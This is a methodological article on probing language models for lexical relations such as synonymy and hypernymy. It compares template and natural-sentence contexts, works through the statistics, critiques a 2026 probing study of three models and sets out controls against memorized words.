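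One of the five tasks was to predict the relation between two words. The English data were 10,000 WordNet pairs, divided equally among synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms, meronyms and unrelated pairs. Isolated vectors again scored only slightly below averaged ones. Vulić and colleagues also gave the classifier a random vector for each word, and it still reached an F1 score of 0.473, where guessing would give about 0.2. Random vectors contain no information about meaning, so the classifier must have learned which words tend to occur in which relation. Since it can get so much of its score without any information from the model, the small gap between isolated and averaged vectors is weak evidence of what the model represents or of whether context matters for relations.

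### Natural sentences in bias tests

Researchers measuring social bias turned to natural text because they distrusted their templates. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced the bleached sentences of the Sentence Encoder Association Test with Reddit comments from 2014. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test keeps the word lists and the effect size d, but draws a random comment for every word, computes d from the resulting hidden states, and repeats this 10,000 times. The combined effect is a weighted average:

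combined d = Σᵢ vᵢ dᵢ / Σᵢ vᵢ, with vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Vᵢ is the estimated variance within draw i, and σ² is the variance between draws, which measures how much the bias depends on context. This is a random-effects model, which medical researchers use to combine trials whose true effects may differ.

Guo and Caliskan describe earlier template results as individual samples from this distribution. The comparison is a useful warning about single templates, although template sentences such as "This is a flower" are not typical of Reddit comments. For some tests the distribution was wide and included both positive and negative values, so a researcher using one template could have reported a bias in either direction.

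The average over ten thousand draws is less reliable than it looks. Guo and Caliskan ran each test twice, once with separate random comments for each model and once with the same comments for all models. The table gives the combined effects for BERT.

| Test | Separate comments | Same comments for all models |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Men's and women's names, career and family | 0.92 | 0.41 |
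| Science and arts, male and female terms | −0.07 | 0.17 |

All six results have p-values below 10⁻³⁰, yet the two versions of the last test have opposite signs. Sampling error cannot explain this, because values of d lie between −2 and 2, so their standard deviation is at most 2 and the average of 10,000 independent draws has a standard error of at most 0.02. The method of selecting comments evidently affected the results in a way that the p-values do not reflect. With a large natural sample, the results therefore no longer depend on one sentence, but they still depend on how the researcher collected the sentences.

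### Rankings of models

The choice between templates and natural text can also change which model looks best. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models on ten datasets of facts. The models were BERT and its relatives, some with biomedical training. They filled in blanks, so the test measured their answers and not their hidden states.

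Two of the collections included the same facts both in templates and in sentences from Wikipedia. In Google-RE, which covers people's births and deaths, the models' first answers were correct on average 9.4% of the time with natural sentences and 2.5% with templates. In T-REx, which covers 41 kinds of fact, they were correct 21% of the time with natural sentences and 11% with templates. On Google-RE, the two original BERT models ranked first and second with both. But Bioformer, a small biomedical model, fell from 7th place with natural sentences to 15th with templates, and the smaller RoBERTa rose from 12th to 7th.

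Some of this may be due to the fixed wording. Shaier and colleagues found that models repeated answers more often when only the person's name in the template changed. They also report an average score of 8.9 for the template "ENTITY (born ___)", 0.0 for "ENTITY was born in ___" and 0.03 for "ENTITY died in ___", and conclude that models do worse on some templates than others. However, the blank in the first template is for a date and the blanks in the others are for a place, so the scores do not isolate the effect of wording.

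Natural sentences also contain more clues. The template for the singer Tan Jiexi gives only the name, while the Wikipedia sentence adds the birthday, the birthplace and the profession. For a new set of biomedical sentences, Shaier and colleagues removed every sentence with parentheses, because an abbreviation there, such as PCN after "penicillin", would often have revealed the missing word. Higher scores on natural text may therefore mean that the model understood the question better or that the extra clues helped it answer.

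These figures suggest that a ranking of models based on one template needs checking with other contexts, especially for models below the top places. They do not predict how much a probing result would change.

### Sentences that contain both words

Even for single words, natural text can reveal the label. In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) trained probes to tell which of 34 classes, such as food, language or organization, a word belongs to in a Wikipedia sentence. In "The Azande speak Zande, which they call Pa-Zande," the probe failed to identify "Zande" as a language from the word alone. It succeeded when given two words of context on each side, because they included "speak". Zhao and colleagues counted this as a success because they wanted to know how well BERT uses context, but in a study of what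 the model represents about the word itself, the context would leak the label.

The problem is much worse for word pairs, because the relation between two words affects which sentences contain both. A search for such sentences will return many fixed phrases that reveal the relation, such as "hot and cold" or "dogs and other animals".

The relation between two words also affects how many natural sentences contain both. If two unrelated words each occur in one sentence in 10,000, independently of each other, they appear together in one sentence in 100 million, and collecting 50 such sentences takes a corpus of about 5 billion sentences. A related pair such as "hot" and "cold" needs a far smaller corpus. A researcher who keeps only pairs with enough sentences will therefore lose most of the unrelated pairs, and those that remain will be unusual. "Dog" and "table", for example, may remain because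 people write about dogs begging at the table, but then the two words share a topic.

One way round this is to give each word its own sentences. The sentences for "hot" then do not depend on its partner, if the researcher excludes any that also contain "cold". Vulić and colleagues predicted relations this way, from two vectors computed separately. But the model never processes the two words together, so the result shows only whether their separate vectors contain enough information to predict the relation. The classifier has to compare the vectors, which a linear probe on joined vectors may be unable to do.

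Another way is to take natural sentences written about other things, cut two words out of each and insert every pair in the gaps. "She put the book next to the lamp" becomes "She put the A next to the B". This removes the selection, but it turns the sentences into templates, and many pairs will sound absurd in them.

If the study needs real sentences with both words, the researcher can at least test whether the surrounding words reveal the relation, by deleting both words from every sentence and training a simple classifier on the rest. If the classifier predicts the relation better than chance, a probe could do so too. The researcher can then drop the most revealing phrases or make them equally common in each class, but subtler cues are harder to remove.

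### What a template leaves open

Templates avoid this leak, but they produce sentences that hardly anyone would write. Bommasani and colleagues object to bleached templates because models learn from meaningful sentences, and "This is ___" is not representative of them. It is also awkward for verbs. If a model handles such sentences poorly, a low probing score may reflect the sentence rather than what the model represents about the words.

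Many templates also don't show which sense of a word is meant. In "Consider bat and animal together", a causal model computes the state at "bat" before any context indicates whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. The state at "animal" is safer to use because it can reflect both words, but WordNet's label still applies to only one sense of "bat".

Averaging over natural contexts does not settle which sense of a word is meant either. If 70% of the sentences with "bat" are about sport, the average is 0.7 times the typical sport vector plus 0.3 times the typical animal vector, and the pair bat/animal depends on the smaller part. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, measured such a loss with fixed vectors like those of word2vec. They trained separate vectors for each word's noun and verb uses. On the same 3,500 verb pairs that Bommasani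 and colleagues used, the correlation with human ratings rose by 0.029, from 0.341. When they averaged each word's noun and verb vectors, weighted by frequency, the correlation fell to 0.337, slightly below the starting value.

Any single vector also leaves out most of what a model computes for a word. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that in BERT, GPT-2 and the older ELMo, one fixed vector explained on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states across contexts. Much of the remaining variance may be irrelevant to a given relation, but a researcher cannot assume this for words with several senses.

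The best remedy is to select contexts by sense. Zhao and colleagues used a corpus in which each occurrence of a word such as "Apple" is labelled with its class, and sampled up to 100 sentences for each combination of word and class. Even then, some sentences are useless, such as one that mentions *Goodfellas* without indicating that it is a film. Without such a corpus, it is simpler to restrict the word list to pairs whose labelled sense is also the most common one.

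### What averaging over templates reduces

Using several templates is a compromise between one template and natural text. To see what it gains, split the probe's score for the correct label of a pair, such as w · h + b for a true hypernym pair, into the same parts as the hidden state in the previous section, plus an error:

score = μ + pair + template + interaction + error

As before, μ is the overall average, and the interaction is a template's extra effect on a particular pair. The error is what changes when the researcher retrains the probe on a different sample of pairs.

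Write V for the variance of each part. If all pairs appear in the same K templates, the template part is equal for all of them and does not affect comparisons between pairs. The variance that disturbs these comparisons is

(V_interaction + V_error) / K

For the average score over N pairs, which is what most studies report, the variance is

V_pair / N + V_template / K + (V_interaction + V_error) / (N · K)

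The next table assumes 1,000 pairs and uses invented variances of 4 for pairs, 2 for templates, 1 for their interactions and 1 for error. Its middle column gives the share of the variance in pairs' average scores that comes from the pairs themselves.

| Templates | Share due to the pairs themselves | Variance of the average over 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 2.006 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.671 |
| 5 | 91% | 0.404 |
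| 10 | 95% | 0.204 |

With one template, almost all the uncertainty in the average comes from the template. Using ten times as many pairs would lower the variance only from 2.006 to 2.0006, while adding two more templates would lower it to 0.671. Studies often have thousands of pairs and very few templates, so standard errors based only on the number of pairs can be far too small for claims about templates in general.

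These formulas assume that the templates are independent, but in practice they are often variations on one sentence. Two of the three templates that Diera and Scherp used join the words with "and". If "and" favours antonyms, averaging over ten templates that all contain it does not remove that advantage. Adding more antonym pairs does not remove it either, because the effect has the same direction for every pair. A set of templates should therefore differ in the infix and the sentence type, not only in the opening words.

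The error part shrinks with K only if the researcher draws a new training sample for each template, because probes trained on the same pairs tend to make the same mistakes. Separating error from interaction also takes at least two training runs per template, since a single run gives only their sum.

A few templates are enough to reduce the variance but too few to estimate it accurately. Under the usual assumption that scores are normally distributed across templates, the 95% interval for the template variance runs from about 0.27 to 40 times the estimate with three templates, and from about 0.47 to 3.3 times with ten. A researcher with three templates should report all three scores instead of a standard deviation.

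The same arithmetic applies to natural sentences, which differ from one another much more than neutral templates do. If their interaction and error variances together are ten times as large as those of templates, 50 sentences are as good as five templates for comparing pairs.

### A rule for choosing

The choice depends mainly on whether the model has to process the two words together.

| What the researcher wants to know | Context to use |
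|---|---|
| Whether the model represents the relation when both words are in its input | Five to ten neutral templates with different infixes, the same ones for every pair |
| Whether each word's own vector contains enough to predict the relation | About 50 natural sentences per word, without the other word of the pair |
| Whether the model represents a property of a single word | About 50 natural sentences, or a template if many words are rare |
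| Whether the model represents the relation in ordinary text | Natural sentences with both words, after the test with both words deleted |
| Whether the code works and which layers look promising | One template |

Most studies of word relations should use several templates. With 5,000 pairs, ten templates produce 50,000 short sentences, a fifth as many as 50 natural contexts per pair would, and every pair appears in the same templates. The researcher should report the score for each template as well as the average, and keep some templates out of training to test whether the probe works in new sentences. If the ranking of models or relations changes from one template to the next, adding more pairs will not resolve the disagreement, and the researcher should not report a ranking.

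## A worked study: four word relations in three models

Diera and Scherp used templates to compare four relations in three causal models, and presented their study at the LREC conference in May 2026. The study is small enough to repeat on one GPU, and it covers every step from the word list to a test on new sentences. Some of its conclusions look different once the numbers are checked, mostly for reasons that could affect any similar study.

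### From WordNet to 15,000 sentences

The dataset has 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms, and 1,000 random pairs. Diera and Scherp assigned 80% of the pairs to training and 20% to testing, and allowed no lemma (the dictionary form of a word) to appear in both sets. If dog/animal is in the training set, for example, cat/animal cannot be in the test set. They put the pairs into templates after this split, so all three versions of a pair are in the same set. If they had split the finished sentences instead, the probe could have learned the label of dog/animal from one template in training and repeated it for another template in testing.

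The study uses five classes of 1,000 word pairs each. Putting every pair into three templates gives 15,000 sentences, of which 12,000 are for training. The other 3,000 form the test set, with 600 sentences from 200 pairs in each class. The table breaks down the templates, along with two formats used only in a later test.

| Sentence | Use | Prefix | Infix | Suffix | Hidden states that can reflect both words |
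|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word A relates to B | Training and testing | The word | relates to | (none) | 1 of 6 |
| A and B are connected | Training and testing | (none) | and | are connected | 3 of 5 |
| Consider A and B together | Training and testing | Consider | and | together | 2 of 5 |
| A occurs with B | Later test | (none) | occurs with | (none) | 1 of 4 |
| A B | Later test | (none) | (none) | (none) | 1 of 2 |

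The last column assumes one token per word and no beginning-of-text marker. Diera and Scherp used mean pooling, which averages the token vectors, so only a sixth of the vectors in the first template can carry information about the pair, compared with three fifths in the second. A probe can compensate for a weak signal with larger weights, but it uses the same weights for all three templates.

The study trained a linear probe at every layer of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B to choose among the five classes. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

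### Accuracy by relation

For each model and class, the table gives the mean accuracy over all layers and the peak accuracy, at the best layer. The last row averages the five classes.

| Class | Pythia-70M, mean | Pythia-70M, peak | GPT-2, mean | GPT-2, peak | Llama 3.1 8B, mean | Llama 3.1 8B, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Antonymy | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
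| Hypernymy | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Hyponymy | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Random pairs | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Even the smallest model scores far above 20%, but only the average over all five classes can safely be compared with that figure. The score for a single class is the share of its sentences that the probe labels correctly, so a probe that defaults to "antonym" in unclear cases scores higher on antonyms and lower on the other classes.

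In the two smaller models, antonyms are easiest, followed by hyponyms, hypernyms and synonyms. Diera and Scherp describe the order as the same in Llama, but there hypernyms have the lowest mean, and their peak is only 0.01 above that of synonyms. The random pairs, which Diera and Scherp call a control, scored above three of the four relations in GPT-2 and Llama, although the paper says they scored below most of them. Their high scores are not a problem, because random pairs are a fifth class with a correct answer, not pairs with random labels. A high score means that the probe recognizes unrelated words.

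The rise from Pythia to Llama is large, but the models differ in more than size. The three models come from different families with different training data. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 numbers and Pythia-70M's have 512, so Llama's probe has eight times as many weights. Llama also has 32 layers to Pythia's six, so its peak is more likely to be high by chance.

Diera and Scherp locate the relations mainly in the middle layers. One of their measures is the centre of mass, which is the average depth of the layers, weighted by accuracy:

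centre = Σₗ depth(l) · accuracy(l) / Σₗ accuracy(l)

Depth runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. The centre was near 0.5 for every relation and model, but it would be exactly 0.5 if all layers were equally accurate. With eleven evenly spaced layers, an accuracy of 0.7 at the last and 0.6 at the others gives a centre of 3.4 / 6.7 ≈ 0.51, even though the peak is at the last layer. The peak layers followed no consistent order and had wide confidence intervals. The safer conclusion is that depth made little difference.

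### Reversed pairs

Diera and Scherp tested whether the probes detect the direction of a relation. They built one test set of hypernym, hyponym and random pairs, and a second in which they swapped the words in each pair and exchanged the hypernym and hyponym labels. The table gives the accuracy on each set.

| Pairs | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.81 |
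| Hyponymy | 0.67 → 0.43 | 0.74 → 0.45 | 0.89 → 0.65 |
| Random | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

On Llama, accuracy fell by 0.07 for hypernymy and by 0.24 for hyponymy. Diera and Scherp conclude that the models favour hypernymy and represent direction unevenly.

The opposite reading is at least as good. If each row follows one set of pairs, as the table's caption suggests, then the correct answer for a reversed hyponym pair is "hypernymy". Where that was the correct answer, Llama's probe was right for 88% of the original hypernym pairs but only 65% of the reversed hyponym pairs. Where the correct answer was "hyponymy", it was right for 89% of the original hyponym pairs and 81% of the reversed hypernym pairs. The large drop is therefore on hypernymy, which is also the harder of the two relations for all three models in the main table.

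A reversed hyponym pair is a hypernym pair, so the gap between 88% and 65% means that the two sets differ in more than word order. One possible cause is how a researcher draws pairs from WordNet. Most of its nouns are specific terms with no hyponyms, so a search for hypernym pairs that starts from random nouns mostly finds specific words and their immediate categories. A search for hyponym pairs has to start from nouns that have hyponyms, which leads to different words. Using every pair in both orders, once in each class, fixes this because the two classes then contain the same words and differ only in their order.

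The test gives good evidence that the averaged hidden states preserve word order. A probe given an average of fixed word vectors would have to label dog/animal and animal/dog alike, so its accuracies in the two orders could add up to at most 1. Llama's add up to 1.69 for hypernym pairs and 1.54 for hyponym pairs, and even Pythia's add up to 1.29 and 1.10. However, this argument holds only if both accuracies come from the same layer, and Diera and Scherp note that the best layers for the two orders often differed. It would be better to report how many pairs the probe labels correctly in both orders at a single layer.

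The example in this part of the paper labels "The word animal relates to dog" as hypernymy, with the general word first, while the pair dog/animal has it second, so anyone repeating the test needs to decide the direction of the labels in advance. The accuracies in the original order are also higher than the peaks in the main table, for example 0.88 instead of 0.75 for hypernymy on Llama. Leaving synonyms and antonyms out of the test set cannot explain the difference, because the score for hypernym pairs depends only on those pairs. If the probe chose among three classes here, chance accuracy is 33%.

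The test leaves out antonyms and synonyms, whose labels should stay the same when the two words are swapped. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) examined such properties for six relations in causal, masked and diffusion models. The models encoded the properties of asymmetric relations only moderately well, and those of symmetric relations less well. The high accuracy on antonyms therefore does not guarantee that a probe would give happy/sad and sad/happy the same label.

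### Cosine similarity without a template

Diera and Scherp also compared the cosine similarity of synonym, antonym and random pairs, within and between groups, without putting the words in a template. In Pythia, synonyms and antonyms differed modestly in the initial vectors, but the difference disappeared in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, all the groups became almost identical, with only a slight difference returning at Llama's last layer. They conclude that cosine similarity is a poor way to detect relations that a probe can find easily.

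This is probably true, but the comparison changes both the measure and the text. Without a template, a word is more likely to come first in the input, and the near-identical values in the middle layers may reflect only the massive activations at that position. A fairer test would compute cosines from the same templated vectors that the probe received, after subtracting each template's average. Even then, the vectors for hot/cold and rich/poor could remain far apart because the pairs have different topics, although the relation is the same.

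### Adding and removing features

Diera and Scherp also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large inventory. They trained probes on these features and kept the ones with the largest probe weights, 256 for Llama and 296 for each of the other two models, or about 1% of the inventory. They then added a relation's features to neutral inputs, or removed them from inputs that had that relation. The first number in each table cell is the net share of items that switched to the relation when its features were added. The second is the share that lost a correct label when those features were removed.

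| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 0.19 / 0.14 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.66 / 0.24 |
| Antonymy | 0.16 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.13 | 0.79 / 0.62 |
| Hypernymy | 0.25 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.69 / 0.35 |
| Hyponymy | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.04 / 0.14 | 0.75 / 0.41 |

Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect. But Diera and Scherp measured all these effects on the probe, not on the text the model produces, and they limit their claims accordingly. Features with large weights in a linear probe are bound to move its score more than random features. The experiment therefore tests how concentrated the probe's evidence is, but leaves open whether the model uses that evidence.

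They infer that Llama spreads hypernymy over many redundant features and keeps hyponymy in a compact set, since removing features disrupted hypernymy less. The shares of items that lost a correct label, 0.35 for hypernymy and 0.41 for hyponymy, hardly support this. Only items that had a correct label could lose it, and dividing the shares by Llama's peak accuracies of 0.75 and 0.84 gives 47% and 49%. This correction is rough because those accuracies belong to the probes on ordinary hidden states. The average change in the probe's score is better evidence for their view, at −0.18 standard deviations for hypernymy and −0.94 for hyponymy.

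### New sentences

Finally, Diera and Scherp tested the Llama probes on the template "A occurs with B" and on the bare pair "A B", neither of which was in the training data. The figures are averages across relations, and the last two columns repeat the feature experiment.

| Sentences | Mean accuracy | Peak accuracy | Switched after adding features | Lost after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
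| Training templates | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| A occurs with B | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| A B | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The row labels here follow from the differences given in the paper's text, such as a fall of 0.24 in the share of switched items for the new template and 0.02 for the bare pair. The first row appears to be the training templates. Its feature results match the previous table, where the four Llama values average 0.72 for adding features and 0.405 for removing them. However, its mean accuracy of 0.72 does not match the main table, which gives 0.77 for the four relations, or 0.79 with the random pairs. From either of those figures, accuracy in the new template fell by about 0.3, not 0.25. The paper also writes the falls in mean accuracy as 25% and 17%, but these are percentage points. Relative to 0.72, the falls are 35% and 24%.

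Diera and Scherp read these results as evidence that the relation signals are "mostly prompt-invariant". They think the hidden states still contain the information and the probe is only badly calibrated for the new sentences. They base this on peak accuracy, which they call largely stable, although it rose by 0.08 in one case and fell by 0.10 in the other.

A probe that does better in a new sentence template than in those it was trained on is suspicious. The likely explanation is that the main table picks the best layer separately for each relation before averaging. Suppose that in a new template the probe at one layer labels every pair an antonym, the probe at the next labels every pair a synonym, and so on through five layers and five classes. Every layer has an accuracy of 0.20, but each class scores 1.00 at one layer, so the average peak is also 1.00. Bad calibration can thus raise this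 peak while it lowers the mean, and a mean of 0.47 with a peak of 0.92 looks like a milder case. Choosing the best layer after averaging over the classes would avoid the problem.

The calibration explanation may still be correct. A mean of 0.47 is well above 0.20, so part of what the probes learned carries over. Subtracting each template's average from the hidden states would test the explanation, as would refitting only the probe's five constants on some pairs in the new template. If accuracy returns to about 0.72, the weights still work and only the offset was wrong. If it stays near 0.5, either the new sentence has changed how the model represents the relations, or the weights had fitted peculiarities of the old sentences.

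The wording of a neutral prompt can greatly affect other measures. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) computes a score from Qwen3 8B's hidden states for entities in a neutral prompt, and correlates this score with how well a linear function can reproduce the model's answers for each of 26 relations. The correlation was between 0.24 and 0.43 for four prompts that began with the entity, such as "[entity] is known for", and between 0.66 and 0.73 for four that put something before it. Most of the apparent effect of wording came from whether the entity was first, since adding only a line break before it raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.66.

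Both of Diera and Scherp's new formats start with a word from the pair. Llama 3.1's tokenizer normally adds a marker before the text, which should protect that word from the effects of being the first token, but GPT-2's tokenizer does not. Their Llama result is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-2 would perform on the same formats.

### Six hundred sentences or two hundred pairs

Each accuracy in the main table comes from 600 test sentences but only 200 pairs. If the probe recognizes dog/animal in one template, it will probably recognize it in the other two, so those sentences add less information than new pairs would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95% interval for an accuracy p from n independent observations as p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 0.75, the half-width is

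1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 600) = 0.035 if all 600 sentences are independent

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.060 if the three versions of a pair always agree

The truth normally lies in between. With N pairs in K templates, and a correlation ρ between the results for two versions of the same pair, the half-width is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K )

| Correlation between versions | Half-width at an accuracy of 0.75 |
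|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 |
| 0.75 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.060 |

Miller reports a close parallel in the MGSM test, which contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the one that treats all 2,500 questions as independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. Three templates with the same correlation would give a half-width of 0.043. Results probably correlate more strongly across templates than across translations, because the two words under study stay the same.

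The half-widths of 0.01 to 0.03 in Diera and Scherp's main table are too small. For synonyms in Pythia, where peak accuracy is 0.49, the paper reports 0.03, but the half-width would be 0.040 with 600 independent sentences and 0.069 with 200 pairs. This hardly affects the comparison of Pythia with Llama, where the gaps are large, but it does affect smaller differences, such as the drop of 0.07 for reversed hypernym pairs on Llama. If we count 200 pairs and treat the two orders as independent, the half-width of that drop is also 0.07, so the true drop could be close to zero. The drop of 0.24 for hyponym pairs has a half-width of 0.08 and is clearly real.

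Resampling by pair gives a suitable interval without estimating ρ. The researcher records whether the probe was right for each sentence, then draws 200 pairs at random, with replacement, from the 200 test pairs of a class. Each time a pair is drawn, all three of its sentences go into the new sample. The researcher computes the accuracy on that sample, repeats the whole procedure from the draw onward 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the accuracies.

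Suppose there are three pairs with three sentences each, and the probe is right for 3, 0 and 2 of their sentences, an accuracy of 5/9. Resampling pairs might draw the first pair twice and the third once, which gives 8/9, or the second pair twice and the third once, which gives 2/9. Resampling nine single sentences would rarely produce such extreme values, because it breaks up the pairs.

The same method can compare two templates or two word orders. The researcher computes both accuracies from each sample of pairs and records the difference. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free Python library, has a function that resamples whole groups of observations in this way, so a pair's sentences can form one group. If many test pairs share a word, as dog/animal and cat/animal do, it's better to put pairs that share a word in the same group.

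Wider intervals do not always change the conclusions. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of how well language models propose research ideas, compared both ways of resampling. Keeping related comparisons together made the intervals 11 to 27% wider, but the models ranked the same in all 10,000 samples.

Resampling pairs treats the three templates as fixed, so the interval applies only to those templates. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how models choose between two names at the end of a sentence. They wanted to generalize to other sentences, so they resampled the templates and then the items within each one. On their stricter measure, an intervention helped in all four models, but the interval excluded zero in only two. With three templates, one sample in nine would contain the same template three times, so this method cannot give a reliable interval for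 Diera and Scherp's data. A simpler check that works with three templates is to leave out each one in turn and see if the conclusion changes. *SameFact* (2026), a study of how models respond to the same safety facts in different formats, did this with 43 template families, after also resampling its matched pairs as groups.

### Questions the design leaves open

Comparing the three training templates cannot isolate the effect of the prefix, infix or suffix, because no two templates differ in only one part. "A and B are connected" and "Consider A and B together" have the same infix but different prefixes and suffixes. "The word A relates to B" differs from both in all three parts. The main table also combines the results for the three templates, so a reader cannot tell whether one of them accounts for most of the errors.

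The two formats in the final test differ only in the infix, "occurs with". Adding it lowered the mean accuracy from 0.55 to 0.47 and raised the peak from 0.74 to 0.92. But the probes had trained on other sentences, so these changes reflect both the infix's effect on the model and how closely each format resembles the training templates. To isolate the infix's effect on the model, a researcher would have to train a new probe on each format.

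The next table lists other questions that would need a change of design.

| Question | Obstacle in this study | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Do larger models represent relations better? | Size, training data and the width of the hidden states change together | Several sizes of Pythia, with hidden states reduced to the same width |
| Does the model combine the two words? | The average includes states from before the second word | Separate probes on each word's state |
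| Are antonyms easy because of their meaning? | Only nouns and verbs can be hypernyms or hyponyms, and two templates contain "and" | Scores for nouns alone, and a template without "and" |
| Do bidirectional models differ? | All three models are causal | The same pairs and templates in BERT or RoBERTa |
| Does the model use the relation? | The feature experiment measures changes in the probe | The same intervention, measured on the words the model predicts |

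## Controls for word identity, chance and the template itself

Even with a well-worded template, a probe may learn only that pairs ending in "animal" are usually hypernym pairs, without comparing the two words. Separate controls are needed to rule this out.

### Memorized words

Levy and colleagues described this error in 2015 for classifiers that used fixed word vectors, and it became known as lexical memorization. To prevent it, they kept every word in the training set out of the test set. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina did the same in *Fine-tuning language models to recognize semantic relations* (2023), where they fine-tuned BERT and T5, a Google model that gives its answer as text, on four collections of word pairs. They entered only the two words, without a template.

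Keeping the training and test sets from sharing words left about a third of the training data. Roussinov and colleagues therefore also trained on equally small sets that shared words with the test set. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's pairs that the model finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. The human scores come from three people who each judged 100 pairs.

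| Collection | BERT, shared words | BERT, no shared words | T5, shared words | T5, no shared words | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K&H+N | 0.933 | 0.733 | 0.963 | 0.719 | 0.98 |
| BLESS | 0.889 | 0.855 | 0.915 | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| ROOT09 | 0.910 | 0.881 | 0.898 | 0.853 | 0.95 |
| EVALution | 0.607 | 0.594 | 0.684 | 0.682 | 0.82 |

The loss ranges from almost nothing to 0.24. EVALution gives a model little to memorize, since each first word occurs in only four or five pairs. But repetition alone doesn't explain the differences. BLESS has just 201 first words for 26,546 pairs, yet BERT lost only 0.034 on it, probably because these words occur with several relations. "Alligator" goes with "swim" as an activity and with "aquatic" as a property, so recognizing "alligator" isn't enough to predict the label, as it would be if the word had the same label in every pair.

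Fine-tuning changes the whole model, so it leaves more room for memorizing than a probe does, but probes can memorize too. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, the 2026 study by Cao and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment with a small network trained on BERT's hidden states. The network detected hypernym pairs with over 90% accuracy when its training data included the specific word but not the general one. When both words were new, accuracy was below 60%, close to chance.

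### Six controls

The controls below are in the order in which they are worth running.

| Control | What it rules out | Result that should cause worry |
|---|---|---|
| No word in both training and test data | Memorized words | A large drop compared with an equally small training set that shares words |
| Only the first or only the second word | Properties of one word, such as how general it is | A score close to the score for the pair |
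| The same words re-paired across classes | Frequency, length and part of speech of single words | A score near chance |
| Random labels | A probe with room to memorize | A score close to the score on real labels |
| An untrained model | Word pieces and positions that reveal the label | A score above chance on new words |
| Slots empty or filled with nonsense words | Fixed text that reveals or favours a label | A score above chance, or one label for most nonsense pairs |

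For the first control, the researcher assigns each word to either the training set or the test set, which discards more data than one might expect. If 80% of the words go to training at random, both words of a pair land there with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both land in the test set with probability 0.04. The remaining 32% of pairs have one word in each set and must be dropped. Of 5,000 pairs, 3,200 remain for training and only 200 for testing. Repeating the split with other assignments tests more pairs, and Cao and colleagues ran theirs ten times with four folds each. They also split by dictionary form, as Diera and Scherp did.

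A probe can pass this control without comparing the words. Roussinov and colleagues trained a model on a collection with separated words, most of them names, and then made up 100 names such as "car air" and "circle air". The model accepted all of them as airlines. It also accepted 30 real airlines as airports, and 62% of the real airlines as record labels. It had apparently learned to accept any name on the right topic, because few of the false pairs in its training data were both names and on topic. Similarly, a probe could learn from "plant" and "tool" what general terms have in common, and apply this to "animal" without having been trained on that word.

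### One word at a time

A probe on single words measures how well such general properties predict the label on their own. In a causal model, the first word's hidden state cannot reflect the second word, so the researcher can probe it without changing the sentence. The second word's state does reflect the first, so the researcher must put the same filler in the first slot every time, as in "Consider something and animal together". In a bidirectional model, each word's state can reflect the other, so both probes need a filler.

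The researcher can then join the two single-word states and train a third probe on them. Its input contains everything each word contributes by itself, so the difference between its score and the score of a probe on the real sentence estimates what the model adds by processing the words together. Acharya and colleagues' word-only baseline served a similar purpose for spelling.

Fixed word vectors are a baseline that needs less compute and is sometimes hard to beat. Cao and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with fastText, which builds one vector per word from its parts. After they subtracted the F1 score of a probe trained on random vectors, Llama scored 0.25 on hypernyms and fastText 0.12, while on antonyms Llama scored 0.15 and fastText 0.16. A good score on antonyms is therefore weak evidence that a model's processing of context helps.

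Llama's hypernym score was 0.49 before the subtraction. Random vectors alone scored 0.24, only because the probe had learned how common each label was.

Cao and colleagues used a bilinear probe, which multiplies every number in one hidden state by every number in the other:

score(r) = h(A)ᵀ Wᵣ h(B) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵣ(i, j) · aᵢ · bⱼ

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are entries in the two state vectors, and Wᵣ holds the weights for relation r. Like the elementwise product of the two vectors, this lets the probe itself compare the words, even when each word has one fixed vector.

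### The same words in new pairs

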